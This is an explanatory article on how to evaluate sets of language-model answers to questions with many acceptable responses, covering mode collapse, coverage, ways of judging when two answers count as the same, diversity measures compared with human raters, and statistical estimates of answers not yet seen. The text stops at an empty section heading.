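# Evaluating sets of answers for questions with many acceptable responses

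## Questions with many acceptable answers and what one answer cannot show

Many questions people ask language models have more than one good answer. "What is the capital of France?" has one, but "Name a capital city in Africa" has more than fifty, and a request for a riddle has more than anyone could write down. To evaluate a model on such open requests, a researcher has to repeat the same request several times and assess the answers as a set, because the set can be poor even when each answer is fine.

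Suppose someone asks two models to name a planet of the solar system, ten times each. One model answers Mars every time. The other answers Mars three times, Jupiter and Saturn twice each, and Venus, Earth and Neptune once each. All twenty answers are correct, so a benchmark that scores each answer separately gives both models full marks, even after averaging over the ten answers. The difference appears only when someone looks at each model's ten answers together and counts one planet for the first model and six for the second. Six is about as many as one could hope for, since a model that picked each of the eight planets with equal probability would name 5.9 different ones in ten tries, on average.

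The *acceptable answers* to a question are all the answers that would count as good, whether or not anyone can list them. For this question, they are the eight planets. The ten responses from one model form a *sample set*. "Mars" and "One example is Mars" are two responses but one *distinct answer*, which counts once however often it occurs. *Coverage* is the share of the acceptable answers that occurs at least once in the sample set. It is one eighth for the model that only returns Mars and six eighths for the other model.

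Real models behave like this too. *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) prints five answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to a request to name one winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Four are Maryam Mirzakhani and one is Terence Tao. Eight people who answered the same request named seven different winners. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times, while the eight people recommended eight different cars. These examples were picked to illustrate a point, so they don't establish how common the pattern is.

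Most benchmarks could not have detected a lack of variety in a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two machine-learning conferences, COLM 2024 and ICLR 2025, and found that over 90% judged a model on a single generation or its best one. They argue that this gives developers a reason to improve the most likely answer and ignore the other answers a model might produce. The count predates most of the benchmarks that now test for variety, so it describes practice up to early 2025.

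Drawing more answers does not fix the problem by itself. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports three common scores for problems with checkable answers: accuracy on one attempt, "pass@16" (at least one of sixteen attempts is correct) and majority vote (the most frequent of the sixteen answers is correct). The planet models would tie on versions of all three, even though two of the scores use the whole sample set. Such scores count variety only as a way of reaching a correct answer, so they don't measure any further variety once a model reaches one reliably.

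### Responses as draws from a distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. To generate a response, software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

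$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

For a fixed prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over responses, and each response is one draw from it. A single answer of "Mars" could come from a model that always answers Mars or from one that answers Mars an eighth of the time.

Independent sampling means that every draw starts from the same prompt in a fresh conversation, so the model cannot see its earlier answers. If it could, it could avoid repeating them, and the evaluator would be measuring its ability to find alternatives on request. Independent draws are also closer to what happens when many users ask the same question separately. However, a small sample can miss answers that the model sometimes gives. A model that answers "Mars" with probability 0.8 will give that answer in all ten draws in about one sample set out of nine.

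*Temperature* is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before each draw. The model computes a score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and the sampling software turns the scores into probabilities by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Take two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ they become 0.94 and 0.06, and at $T = 2$ they become 0.67 and 0.33. Near zero the software picks the most probable token almost every time. High temperatures bring out rarer answers and also raise the odds of tokens that make no sense. Many systems add nucleus sampling, or "top-p", which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a chosen total probability and discards the tail, rare but good answers included.

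Researchers choose these settings differently. Zhang and colleagues draw ten responses at temperature 1 and call this the best case for diversity, since most commercial interfaces default to lower temperatures or to nucleus sampling. Karouzos and colleagues draw sixteen at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, draw five at top-p 0.9 and compare low, medium and high temperatures. "High" is 2.0 for the GPT and Gemini models but 1.0 for Claude because the permitted ranges differ, so temperature 1 is not the maximum for every model. Counts of distinct answers from these papers cannot be compared without adjustment.

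### Base models, post-training and mode collapse

Several rounds of training produce the distribution that users see. Pretraining on a large body of text yields a *base model*, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant. *Alignment training* is the part of post-training meant to make the model behave as people want.

Three methods recur in the literature on diversity. Olmo 3, an open model family, uses them in sequence, and its developers released the model as it stood after each stage. Karouzos and colleagues report the quantities for the version that reasons at length before answering.

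- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million, which two other models had written.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. This stage took about 200,000 pairs.
- Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model generate its own responses, scores them, and makes high-scoring responses more probable. Olmo 3 went through about 105,000 prompts at this stage.

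The score in RL can come from an automatic check, such as comparing a sum with the known result. Olmo 3's reasoning version used rewards of this type. No such check exists for a poem or a piece of advice, so developers often use a *reward model*, a separate model whose scores are meant to predict human preference. Like most benchmarks, it scores one response at a time.

A model shows *mode collapse* when its responses concentrate on one or a few answers although others are equally acceptable. (The mode of a distribution is its most probable value.) A model that always returns Paris for the capital of France hasn't collapsed, since no other answer is acceptable. The definition doesn't specify a cause, so a base model could show mode collapse before any alignment training. Zhang and colleagues describe mode collapse more strongly, as an "inability" to generate diverse outputs, but ten samples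 can only show what a model tends to do. The same researchers found that models come up with many more alternatives when a user keeps asking for a different answer.

### What variation each kind of question calls for

A model's answers show mode collapse only if other answers would also have been acceptable, so an evaluator has to know how acceptable answers can differ before counting them. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight kinds and define a meaningful difference between answers for each kind.

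| Kind of request | Example | What should differ between responses |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing, apart from wording |
| A list of correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die. | The option drawn |
| Problem with one answer and several methods | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method, with the answer fixed |
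| Open-ended problem or design | Design a room for comfort and minimal energy consumption. | The solution strategy |
| Encyclopaedic question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Creative elements such as plot, genre or setting |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The view or perspective |

The top two rows differ by a few words but require opposite behaviour. In the top row, variety is harmful. On questions with a single correct answer, Jain and colleagues found that high temperatures and general requests for "different" responses produced an average of two different answers across five responses. When answers to such a question differ, at least one must be wrong. When the instruction stated that the question had one correct answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave only one.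 That answer could still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake in all five responses. Nearly all these questions came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions so hard that GPT-4o gets fewer than 40% right.

When a question asks for a Spanish-speaking country, any such country is acceptable, and the question doesn't specify how often each should come up. A request to roll a fair 20-sided die does set the proportions, since each face should appear on average once in twenty rolls. GPT-4o's five printed rolls of such a die in Zhang and colleagues are 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. Five rolls of a fair die would fall within so narrow a span only about once in ninety attempts. People are a doubtful standard of comparison here, since the eight human "rolls" of the same die include nothing below 7.

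Correct answers to the question of how many divisors 196 has should differ only in method. One can list all nine divisors, or factor 196 into $2^2 \times 7^2$ and multiply $(2+1)(2+1)$. An evaluator who compared final answers would find no diversity and might wrongly call that a failure. Comparing wording instead would turn up plenty of diversity, but possibly none in method. Karouzos and colleagues likewise treat diversity in mathematics as using different strategies to reach the same answer. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, models did not change method when asked generally for a different response, but they used two or three methods across five responses when asked specifically to vary the method.

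In creative work, the differences that matter are in the ideas rather than the wording. GPT-4o's five names for a dappled-gray filly were Silver Mist, Silvermist twice, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. People suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. An owner who asked for a second idea would get little from the model's list, although most riders would probably like Silvermist better than Greg.

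Recommendations and opinions are the hard case, because variety isn't obviously a virtue there. Zhang and colleagues point out that any one person will keep recommending the same car, while a population will recommend many. Five RAV4s are therefore what one would expect from a model that should resemble a single adviser, but a failure in a model that should stand in for a population. They also note that steady answers matter in medicine and law but can impose one view on everybody. They leave the question open, and say that their benchmark does not address how much variety users want. Jain and colleagues in effect settle it, because their taxonomy lists different views as the thing to look for. When Jain and colleagues sorted the 100 hand-written prompts of NoveltyBench into their eight kinds, they classified 44 as advice and opinion, so a low score on that set partly reflects a contestable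 judgement about what a model ought to be.

The sorting seems fairly robust. Two of the researchers independently labelled about 200 prompts and disagreed on 11. In a small user study, eleven people judged whether the responses in each of 105 pairs differed meaningfully, and eleven others judged the same pairs using the criterion for that kind of request. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. People apparently apply something like these criteria without instruction, although the study left out mathematics because the participants lacked the training to compare methods.

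An evaluator has to classify prompts one by one, because the kind of prompt often can't be determined from a description of what the user is doing. Jain and colleagues matched their kinds of prompt to published lists of what people use ChatGPT and Claude for. Every text-based use fitted at least one kind, but many fitted several. "Seeking information" on the ChatGPT list fitted four, from questions with one correct answer to requests for advice.

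### Older versions of the problem in search and translation

Researchers on search engines met the same difficulty decades ago. The usual measures judged each document in isolation, so ten copies of one relevant page could earn a high score. Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, cite a collection of government web pages in which more than 17% of the documents were essentially duplicates. They distinguish novelty, which means not repeating what the user has already seen, from diversity, which means serving the different things a query might mean ("jaguar" may mean a car, a cat or a guitar). Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003), in *Beyond Independent Relevance*, had already proposed scoring a list by the share of a topic's subtopics that its first results cover, which is coverage as defined above with subtopics in place of answers.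 For a query about applications of robotics, assessors had read through the documents and identified 35 subtopics, from spot-welding to inventory control. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that how finely to divide a topic is inevitably vague and subjective. Ju, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Coverage*, continue this approach by training a search system to find documents that together hold many different relevant facts, so that a language model can write a fuller report from the results.

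In *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Moffat and Zobel (2008) object to recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system finds, because the user of a real system cannot judge it. Their measure assumes a reader who looks at the first result and, after each result, continues to the next with a fixed probability $p$. At $p = 0.8$, this reader sees five results on average and reaches the tenth about 13% of the time, so later results add little to the score. The measure scores each result independently, so duplicates also earn credit. Zhang and colleagues later applied this reader model to language models but gave repeated answers no credit. The objection to recall has less force for language models than for search because, although one person asking for a horse's name never learns what the model left out, a thousand people asking the same question collectively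 receive the sample set.

Duolingo, a language-learning company, grades learners against lists of accepted translations, and in 2020 it invited research teams to generate such lists automatically. *Simultaneous Translation and Paraphrase for Language Education* (Mayhew, Bicknell and colleagues, 2020) describes the scoring, which combines precision (the share of a system's translations that are on the list) with a recall that gives more weight to the translations learners use most. For "is my explanation clear?", the ready-made machine translation into Portuguese, "a minha explicação está clara?", is on the list and has a weight of 0.111. A system that submits only this sentence has perfect precision and a recall of 0.111, so its combined score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.20 out of 1. Over the whole Portuguese test, one machine translation per prompt scored 0.213 and the best teams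 scored about 0.55.

Duolingo could score this way because people had already compiled the lists of translations and a program could match submissions to them after ignoring punctuation and capitals. The lists averaged from about 56 translations per prompt in Vietnamese to about 346 in Japanese. Nobody has a list of all good riddles, and exact matching that ignores only punctuation and capitals would count "Silver Mist" and "Silvermist" as two different names for a horse.

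## Deciding when two answers count as the same

An evaluator who counts distinct answers needs a rule for which responses count as the same, and the count can change with the rule. Under exact matching, GPT-4o's five horse names include four distinct answers, because Silver Mist and Silvermist are treated as different. An evaluator who ignores spaces and capitals counts three. One who thinks all the names express a single idea, a silvery horse in the moonlight, counts one.

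### Four pairs of responses and five rules

Four pairs of responses bring out the differences between the common rules.

- A paraphrase: "Not much." and "Very little, it was uneventful.", in reply to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes.
- A story with only the names changed: "Mara finds a locked door in the cellar, and Tom warns her not to open it." and "Ines finds a locked door in the cellar, and Paul warns her not to open it."
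- Two metaphors in similar wording: "Time is a river that carries everything away." and "Time is a thief that carries everything away."
- One answer and a list: "Nairobi" and "Nairobi, Accra, Cairo, Dakar and Lusaka", in reply to a request for a capital city in Africa.

The paraphrase pair comes from *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020), and the other pairs are invented. Most readers would probably count the paraphrases as one answer, the two stories as one, and the metaphors as two. The list is harder to classify because it contains the shorter answer and four others.

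The table gives the verdict each rule implies. The entries for embedding similarity are only expectations, since the result depends on the embedding model and the cut-off.

| Pair | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Entailment both ways | Same entry on a reference list | Functional equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Different (0) | Same, if the model looks past wording | Same | Same | Same |
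| Names changed | Similar (0.78) | Same | Different | Depends on whether the list records names | Same |
| Two metaphors | Similar (0.78) | Probably same | Different | Different, if the list has both | Different |
| One answer and a list | Mostly different (0.17) | Depends on the cut-off | Different, since entailment runs one way | One entry against five | Depends on which the user sees first |

*Word overlap* here is the number of words two responses share, divided by the number of different words in the two together. The paraphrases share no words. The two stories share 14 of 18 words and the metaphors 7 of 9. These ratios are equal, so no cut-off on this score can count the stories as the same and the metaphors as different. Researchers usually count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *Distinct-n* is the share of n-grams in a sample set that are unique, and *self-BLEU* averages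 the n-gram overlap between responses. Longer n-grams capture word order, but matching them still doesn't show that "not much" and "very little" mean the same.

*Embedding similarity* is meant to solve that problem. A model turns each text into a vector, and the usual score for two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

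A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, show that this score can be low for matching ideas and high for different ones. They asked people and language models for ideas for fitness products. Two people suggested eating more fruit every day, in different words, and their ideas had a similarity of only 0.37. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both suggested by language models, scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. If the cut-off were low enough for the two fruit ideas to count as the same, the kettlebell and the jump rope would also count as the same.

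Deng and colleagues picked those pairs to make a point, but they also found a systematic difference between measures. The standardized gap in diversity between people and an unmodified language model was roughly two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as when measured with categories of ideas. Both kinds of measure ranked the experimental conditions in the same order. Embeddings may therefore be more reliable for judging which of two sources is more varied than for judging by how much.

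The choice of embedding model also determines which differences count. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model for meaning, the average distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for language models. With an embedding model for style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for language models. The two scales are not comparable. Depending on the embedding model, an evaluator could correctly report either that the two groups of essays were about equally varied in meaning or that the language models' essays were far more uniform in style.

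*Natural language inference* is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A strict rule counts two answers as the same only if each entails the other. This rule handles the paraphrases and the metaphors well, but it separates the two stories, because a fact about Mara implies nothing about Ines. It also counts a list and one of its items as different answers, because "Nairobi and Accra are African capitals" entails "Nairobi is an African capital" but not the reverse.

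Treating responses as the same whenever they don't contradict each other would merge "Nairobi is an African capital" and "Accra is an African capital," two different answers that are both true. Requiring each response to entail the other would separate almost all long responses, since two essays rarely imply every detail of each other. Entailment also applies only to claims that can be true or false, so it can't be used to compare names such as "Silver Mist."

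When an evaluator has a list of acceptable answers or answer categories, a language model acting as an *LLM judge* can assign each response to an entry. Two responses count as the same if they are assigned to the same entry. Deng and colleagues built such a list for fitness products, with nine industry contexts, nine psychological needs and ten product forms. Every idea gets one label of each type. For example, a portable dumbbell set for travellers is labelled "Strength & Muscle", "Convenience & Access" and "Traditional Equipment". The 810 possible combinations are detailed enough for many purposes, but a resistance band for hotel rooms would presumably get the same three labels as the dumbbells.

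Someone also has to decide what the list records. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) uses an LLM judge to sort stories into nine genres, three styles and three tones, and separately counts how many named characters and places recur across stories. Under this scheme, the stories about Mara and Ines match in genre, style and tone but differ completely in names. Counting names is reasonable for people who want a model to stop reusing them, but it would also reward a model for changing only the names in a plot.

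The evaluator also has to decide how to score a response that lists several answers. If the judge counts "Nairobi, Accra, Cairo, Dakar and Lusaka" as five answers, that response earns as much coverage as five separate ones, and a model can raise its score by listing answers instead of choosing one. The evaluator could count only the first city or reject the response because the user asked for one city. Either rule is defensible, but the evaluator has to apply the same one to every model.

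### Functional equivalence and the NoveltyBench classifier

In NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues count two responses as different if and only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Otherwise, the responses are *functionally equivalent*. Their example of equivalence is a story retold with an identical plot and different character names. Two different metaphors would count as different for most people who asked for a metaphor.

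This definition seems closer than the others to the reason for wanting variety, but it leaves some cases open. A user who has seen the list of five capitals gains nothing from "Nairobi", but the list might still help a user who has seen only "Nairobi". Whether a second answer adds anything also depends on the user. One person naming a horse may see no point in "Luna Mist" after "Silver Mist", while another may love it.

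Asking users about every pair would be impractical, so Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict their answers. They labelled 1,100 pairs of responses that a range of models gave to their hand-written prompts and to prompts from real ChatGPT users. They trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a pretrained language model suited to classification, on 1,000 of the pairs and tested it on the other 100. The paper credits one researcher with the annotation and gives no measure of agreement between annotators, so it is hard to know how often another person would have chosen the same labels.

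In the main text, Zhang and colleagues report that this classifier was 79% accurate on the 100 held-out pairs, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.811. In an appendix, they report 71.0% accuracy with the same F1, and they don't explain the discrepancy. The higher figure is more likely to be correct because it is consistent with the F1 score. With 21 errors in 100 pairs, 45 correct verdicts in one class and 34 in the other give an F1 of 0.811. With 29 errors, no whole number of correct verdicts gives an F1 that rounds to 0.811. Even if 79% is correct, the margin of error on 100 pairs is about eight points in either direction.

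The appendix also compares the DeBERTa classifier with BLEU and ROUGE (which measure word overlap), BERTScore (which compares embeddings) and two OpenAI models fine-tuned on the same labels. DeBERTa did best, with an AUC of 0.81, which means it scores a random equivalent pair higher than a random non-equivalent pair 81% of the time.

An error rate of about a fifth can noticeably distort counts of distinct answers. If the classifier wrongly separated one equivalent pair in five, independently each time, NoveltyBench's counting method would find about two distinct answers on average in ten responses that all mean the same. The real rate must be lower for near-identical responses, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers in ten across the whole benchmark. The classifier can also wrongly merge answers that differ, and varied sample sets offer more opportunities for that. Both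 kinds of error therefore tend to narrow the gap between the scores of repetitive and varied models.

### From pairs to groups

A verdict on pairs doesn't yet give a count. NoveltyBench forms groups by taking the responses one at a time:

1. The first response starts a class of its own.
2. For each later response, the program picks one random member of every existing class and runs the classifier on each resulting pair.
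3. If the classifier finds a match, the response joins the first matching class. If not, it starts a new class.

The number of distinct answers is the final number of classes. Sorting ten responses into classes takes nine comparisons if they all match and 45 if none do.

The method would give a stable result if "same as" were *transitive*, meaning that whenever A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C. Neither a trained classifier nor people's sense of similarity is guaranteed to work this way. For example, among GPT-4o's horse names, Silver Mist might match Luna Mist, and Luna Mist might match Luna Cascade, but Silver Mist might not match Luna Cascade.

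If the order is Silver Mist, Luna Cascade, Luna Mist, the first two names start separate classes. Luna Mist matches both, but the program adds it to Silver Mist's class because it finds that class first, so the count is two.

If the names come in the order Silver Mist, Luna Mist, Luna Cascade, the first two form one class. The program then compares Luna Cascade with a random member of that class. If it draws Luna Mist, Luna Cascade joins the class and the count is one, but if it draws Silver Mist, Luna Cascade starts a new class and the count is two.

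The three names and the three verdicts stay the same in all six orders, but the count varies. It is always two when Luna Mist comes last, and otherwise it is one or two with equal probability, so the average is 1.67. The list of capitals causes the same problem because it may match both "Nairobi" and "Accra", which don't match each other.

Comparing every pair would remove the element of chance, but the evaluator would still have to choose how to group the responses. If A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C, letting matches form a chain gives one class, while requiring every member of a class to match every other gives two. Assigning each response to exactly one entry on a reference list avoids this problem, because having the same entry is transitive.

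### Testing the measures against people

Tevet and Berant ran the first systematic test of diversity measures. They separated *form* (how a response is worded) from *content* (what it means). Crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as they could. Each worker then chose one of those responses and rephrased it five times without changing its meaning. A measure of content diversity should score the original five responses higher than the five rephrasings.

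The researchers collected 200 sets for each of three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and completing a sentence from its first three words. Ten other workers rated the diversity of each set. The table shows the share of sets each measure classified correctly with its best cut-off. Guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies | Three-word openings |
|---|---|---|---|
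| Distinct n-grams | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Best embedding model | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings of diversity | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Human raters did best on all three tasks and n-grams did worst. On replies, embeddings came within two points of the human raters. The researchers chose each cut-off knowing the correct answers, so the scores are best cases. The test also compares extremes, so a measure that can tell five separate ideas from five versions of one idea may still fail on closer cases, such as the kettlebell and the jump rope.

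A second test gave the opposite ranking. Tevet and Berant generated responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and checked how well each measure tracked the temperature. On replies, distinct n-grams had a rank correlation of 0.89 with temperature, and human ratings had 0.81. They conclude that temperature affects the form of responses more than their meaning. They used GPT-2 and another model of that period, so this may not hold for current models. Still, a researcher who validates diversity measures by raising the temperature could choose the one most sensitive to wording.

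Human ratings also have weaknesses. In pilot experiments with graduate students, Tevet and Berant found that raters gave low diversity scores to sets that were varied but badly written. They therefore asked the crowd workers to judge the quality of one response first, then ignore quality when rating diversity. Raters also struggled with sets of more than ten responses. Asking people to rate the similarity of each pair didn't help. In the temperature test on replies, averaged pair ratings had a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for ratings of whole sets, and cost three times as much. This gives some reason to doubt methods that judge a set only by comparing pairs, though the test mainly varied wording.

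Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, used an LLM judge instead of people for most of the ratings. Three language models were given words such as "dog", "park" and "couple" and asked to write sets of four plausible sentences containing them. GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared pairs of sets and checked how often each of 12 measures matched GPT-4o on which set was more diverse. They dropped pairs whose ratings were within half a point of each other, which removed the hardest cases.

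Self-BLEU on runs of three words agreed with GPT-4o on 48% to 53% of pairs, depending on which model wrote the sentences, which is about chance level. The embedding-based measures agreed on 72% to 81%. Most of the gap came from deliberately bad text, such as nonsensical sentences and sentences with their words shuffled. On sentences by GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o on 73.5% of well-written pairs but only 27.6% of bad ones, while one of the best embedding measures agreed on 80% to 81% of both. On another dataset, where models explain why a statement makes no sense, word-based and embedding-based measures did about equally well.

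These results depend on GPT-4o judging sets much as people would. Five annotators with linguistic training compared 70 pairs of sets, and GPT-4o agreed with them 80.6% of the time on average. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another (Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.45), so no judge could have matched all of them. But all 70 pairs were well written, so the annotators did not check GPT-4o on the bad text, where the measures differed most. GPT-4o was also instructed not to treat nonsense as diversity, which may partly explain the embedding measures' advantage on that text.

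Embeddings didn't discount nonsense either. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala found that, on average, every measure gave bad sentences higher diversity scores than good ones. Raters may undervalue variety in poor text, while automatic measures overvalue it, so a disagreement between them doesn't by itself show which is wrong about the variety.

Two studies from 2026 report higher agreement. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked five experts to compare the diversity of research proposals in pairs. Three embedding-based measures agreed with the experts in 87%, 82% and 81% of comparisons. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos checked the LLM judge that labels the genre, style and tone of stories. It agreed with people on 89.86% of labels, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (91.63%). But choosing among three tones is easier than deciding whether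 two plots are the same, and raw agreement can be high by chance when one label is common.

These percentages can't be used to rank embeddings, judges and classifiers because they come from different tasks. Chen, Tong and colleagues compared whole groups of proposals, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos labelled single stories, and the NoveltyBench classifier was applied to pairs of responses. Agreement is also higher when the items being compared differ more.

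In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) test 21 embedding-based measures without using raters. They build datasets of 10,000 items, controlling how many categories there are, how evenly the items fill them and how far apart the categories lie, and check whether each measure rises when it should. Several alternatives outperformed the most common measure, the average distance between pairs, and the measures did worse on real text than on simulated data. The categories in the real text are Wikipedia topics, so that test shows whether a measure can detect a new topic, but not whether it can tell two riddles apart.

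### Bias in LLM judges

LLM judges can be biased by the order in which they see the sets. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it picked the second in 87% of cases, even though they had randomized the order. They avoided the problem by having GPT-4o rate each set on a scale instead of choosing between them.

A language model judge may also favour text like its own. Quality could influence its diversity ratings, as it does with people, so a judge that finds familiar prose better written might also rate it as more varied. The commonsense study doesn't test for this, but its design limits the effect. Both sets in a pair came from the same model, so a general preference for one model's style would affect both. The risk is greater when a judge compares people's answers with language models' answers, because only the models' answers resemble the judge's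 own text.

Deng and colleagues faced this risk because they used GPT-4o to label ideas from both GPT-4o and people. Their findings held when they repeated the labelling with Gemini 2.5 Flash and when they generated the ideas with two other models. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, similarly used an OpenAI model as the judge while searching for prompts that make responses more varied, then a Gemini model to score the results. Results from their n-gram and embedding measures were mostly in the same direction as the judge's. Swapping judges can expose one model's preference for its own text, but detecting a preference that all language models share would take human ratings of the same responses. Chen, He and colleagues list human studies of how readers judge diversity as future work.

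## Measuring coverage and diversity

After grouping the responses into distinct answers, an evaluator can count how often each answer appears. For example, two models might each be asked ten times to name a planet. Model A answers Mars seven times, Saturn twice and Earth once. Model B answers Mars four times, Saturn three times and Earth three times. Both models give three distinct answers, but B spreads its responses more evenly across them.

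If a question has $S$ acceptable answers and $D$ of them occur in the sample set, coverage is $D/S$. Models A and B both have a coverage of 3/8, so this measure does not distinguish them. Computing coverage also requires knowing $S$.

*Diversity* scores don't require knowing how many acceptable answers exist, because they measure only how the responses in a set differ from one another. They therefore can't show which answers are missing. A model that names only Mars, Saturn and Earth, each equally often, would get the same diversity score if the solar system had three planets instead of eight.

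### Coverage depends on the number of samples

Ten responses with one answer each contain at most ten distinct answers, so ten draws can never cover more than a fifth of a list of 50. The realistic ceiling is lower still, because random draws repeat themselves. If a model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, all $k$ draws miss it with probability $(1-p_i)^k$. The expected number of distinct answers is therefore

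$$E[D_k] = \sum_i \left[1 - (1-p_i)^k\right]$$

A uniform model over the eight planets would name an average of $8(1-(7/8)^{10}) \approx 5.9$ different planets in ten draws, a coverage of 0.74. It would need about 22 draws on average to name all eight. The coverage of 0.375 for A and B looks less poor when compared with 0.74 instead of 1.

The formula also predicts how much a skewed model gains from more draws. *SimpleStrat* (Wong, Orlovskiy and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 puts 87% of its probability on California when a user asks for a US state. If the other 49 states shared the remaining 13% equally, the model would name about 12 different states in 100 draws on average, compared with about 43 for a uniform model. Even the uniform model would miss some, so 100 draws are too few to test whether a model can name every state.

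Larger samples help little if the missing answers have almost no probability. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ModeBench, a set of problems with many correct solutions each, such as colouring a graph, reaching a target number by arithmetic or writing a Python program. A program checks each response and identifies which solution it is, so nobody has to judge whether two responses are the same. As the number of responses per problem rose to 512, the coverage of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026, levelled off far below full coverage in several of the five kinds of problem.

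The Python problems were the extreme case. They have several hundred known solutions on average, but about five hundred draws produced only one to four of them. A model that sampled uniformly from 300 solutions would be expected to produce about 246 of them in 512 draws, so the sample size can't explain the result.

### Estimating what has not appeared

After ten draws, an evaluator may want to estimate the chance that an eleventh will produce a new answer. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, crediting Alan Turing with the idea. It bases the estimate on the number of answers that occur exactly once.

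Set any one of the ten responses aside and compare it with the other nine. Its answer is new to them only if it occurs once in the whole set. The share of responses for which this is true therefore estimates how often a further draw brings an unseen answer. With $f_1$ answers seen once in $n$ draws, the *Good-Turing* estimate is

$$P(\text{next answer is unseen}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

For Model A, only Earth occurs exactly once, so the estimate is 1/10. For Model B, no planet occurs exactly once, so the estimate is zero. Ten draws give little support for that zero, because if B gave Jupiter with a probability of 5%, ten draws would miss it about 60% of the time.

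The number of unseen answers is harder to estimate than their total probability, because one answer with a probability of 1% and a hundred with 0.01% each look much the same in a small sample. A common lower bound on the total number of answers, due to the statistician Anne Chao, is the number of distinct answers seen plus $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of answers seen once and twice. Model A gave three distinct planets, one of them once and another twice, so its lower bound is 3.5 planets.

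Both estimates concern the answers a model would eventually generate, not all the acceptable ones. If a model asked to name a planet has answered "Mars" ten times, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that its next answer will be new is zero. That may be exactly right even though seven acceptable planets are missing. A new answer could also be wrong, so an evaluator still has to check it.

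Wong and colleagues asked GPT-4o 100 times, at temperature 1.5, to name one of the five Great Lakes. Lake Huron came up once and Lake Ontario never did. If Huron was the only answer that occurred once, the unseen answers together have an estimated probability of 1%, so the evaluator should expect to need at least 100 more draws to see Ontario.

To estimate what the model leaves out altogether, an evaluator needs acceptable answers from another source, most obviously people. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) splits 4,000 human suggestions for using a rope into two halves, using one as the reference and the other to measure how much of it a fresh sample of human answers covers. Judged by embeddings, the human answers covered 89% of the reference, while the same number of model answers covered 35% on average, or about 0.40 of the human figure. Like the 5.9 planets above, the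 human figure is the coverage to expect from a sample of this size.

An older attempt, *Mark-Evaluate* (2020), evaluated generated text with population-estimation methods, which ecologists use to count animals. In one test, the researchers compared 4,000 sentences with a reference set of 4,000 sentences on five topics, then removed topics one at a time from the first set. The scores fell as topics disappeared, as they should. But removing a whole topic is a coarse change, and the test doesn't show whether the method would detect a model that always tells the same riddle.

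### Why pass@k is not coverage

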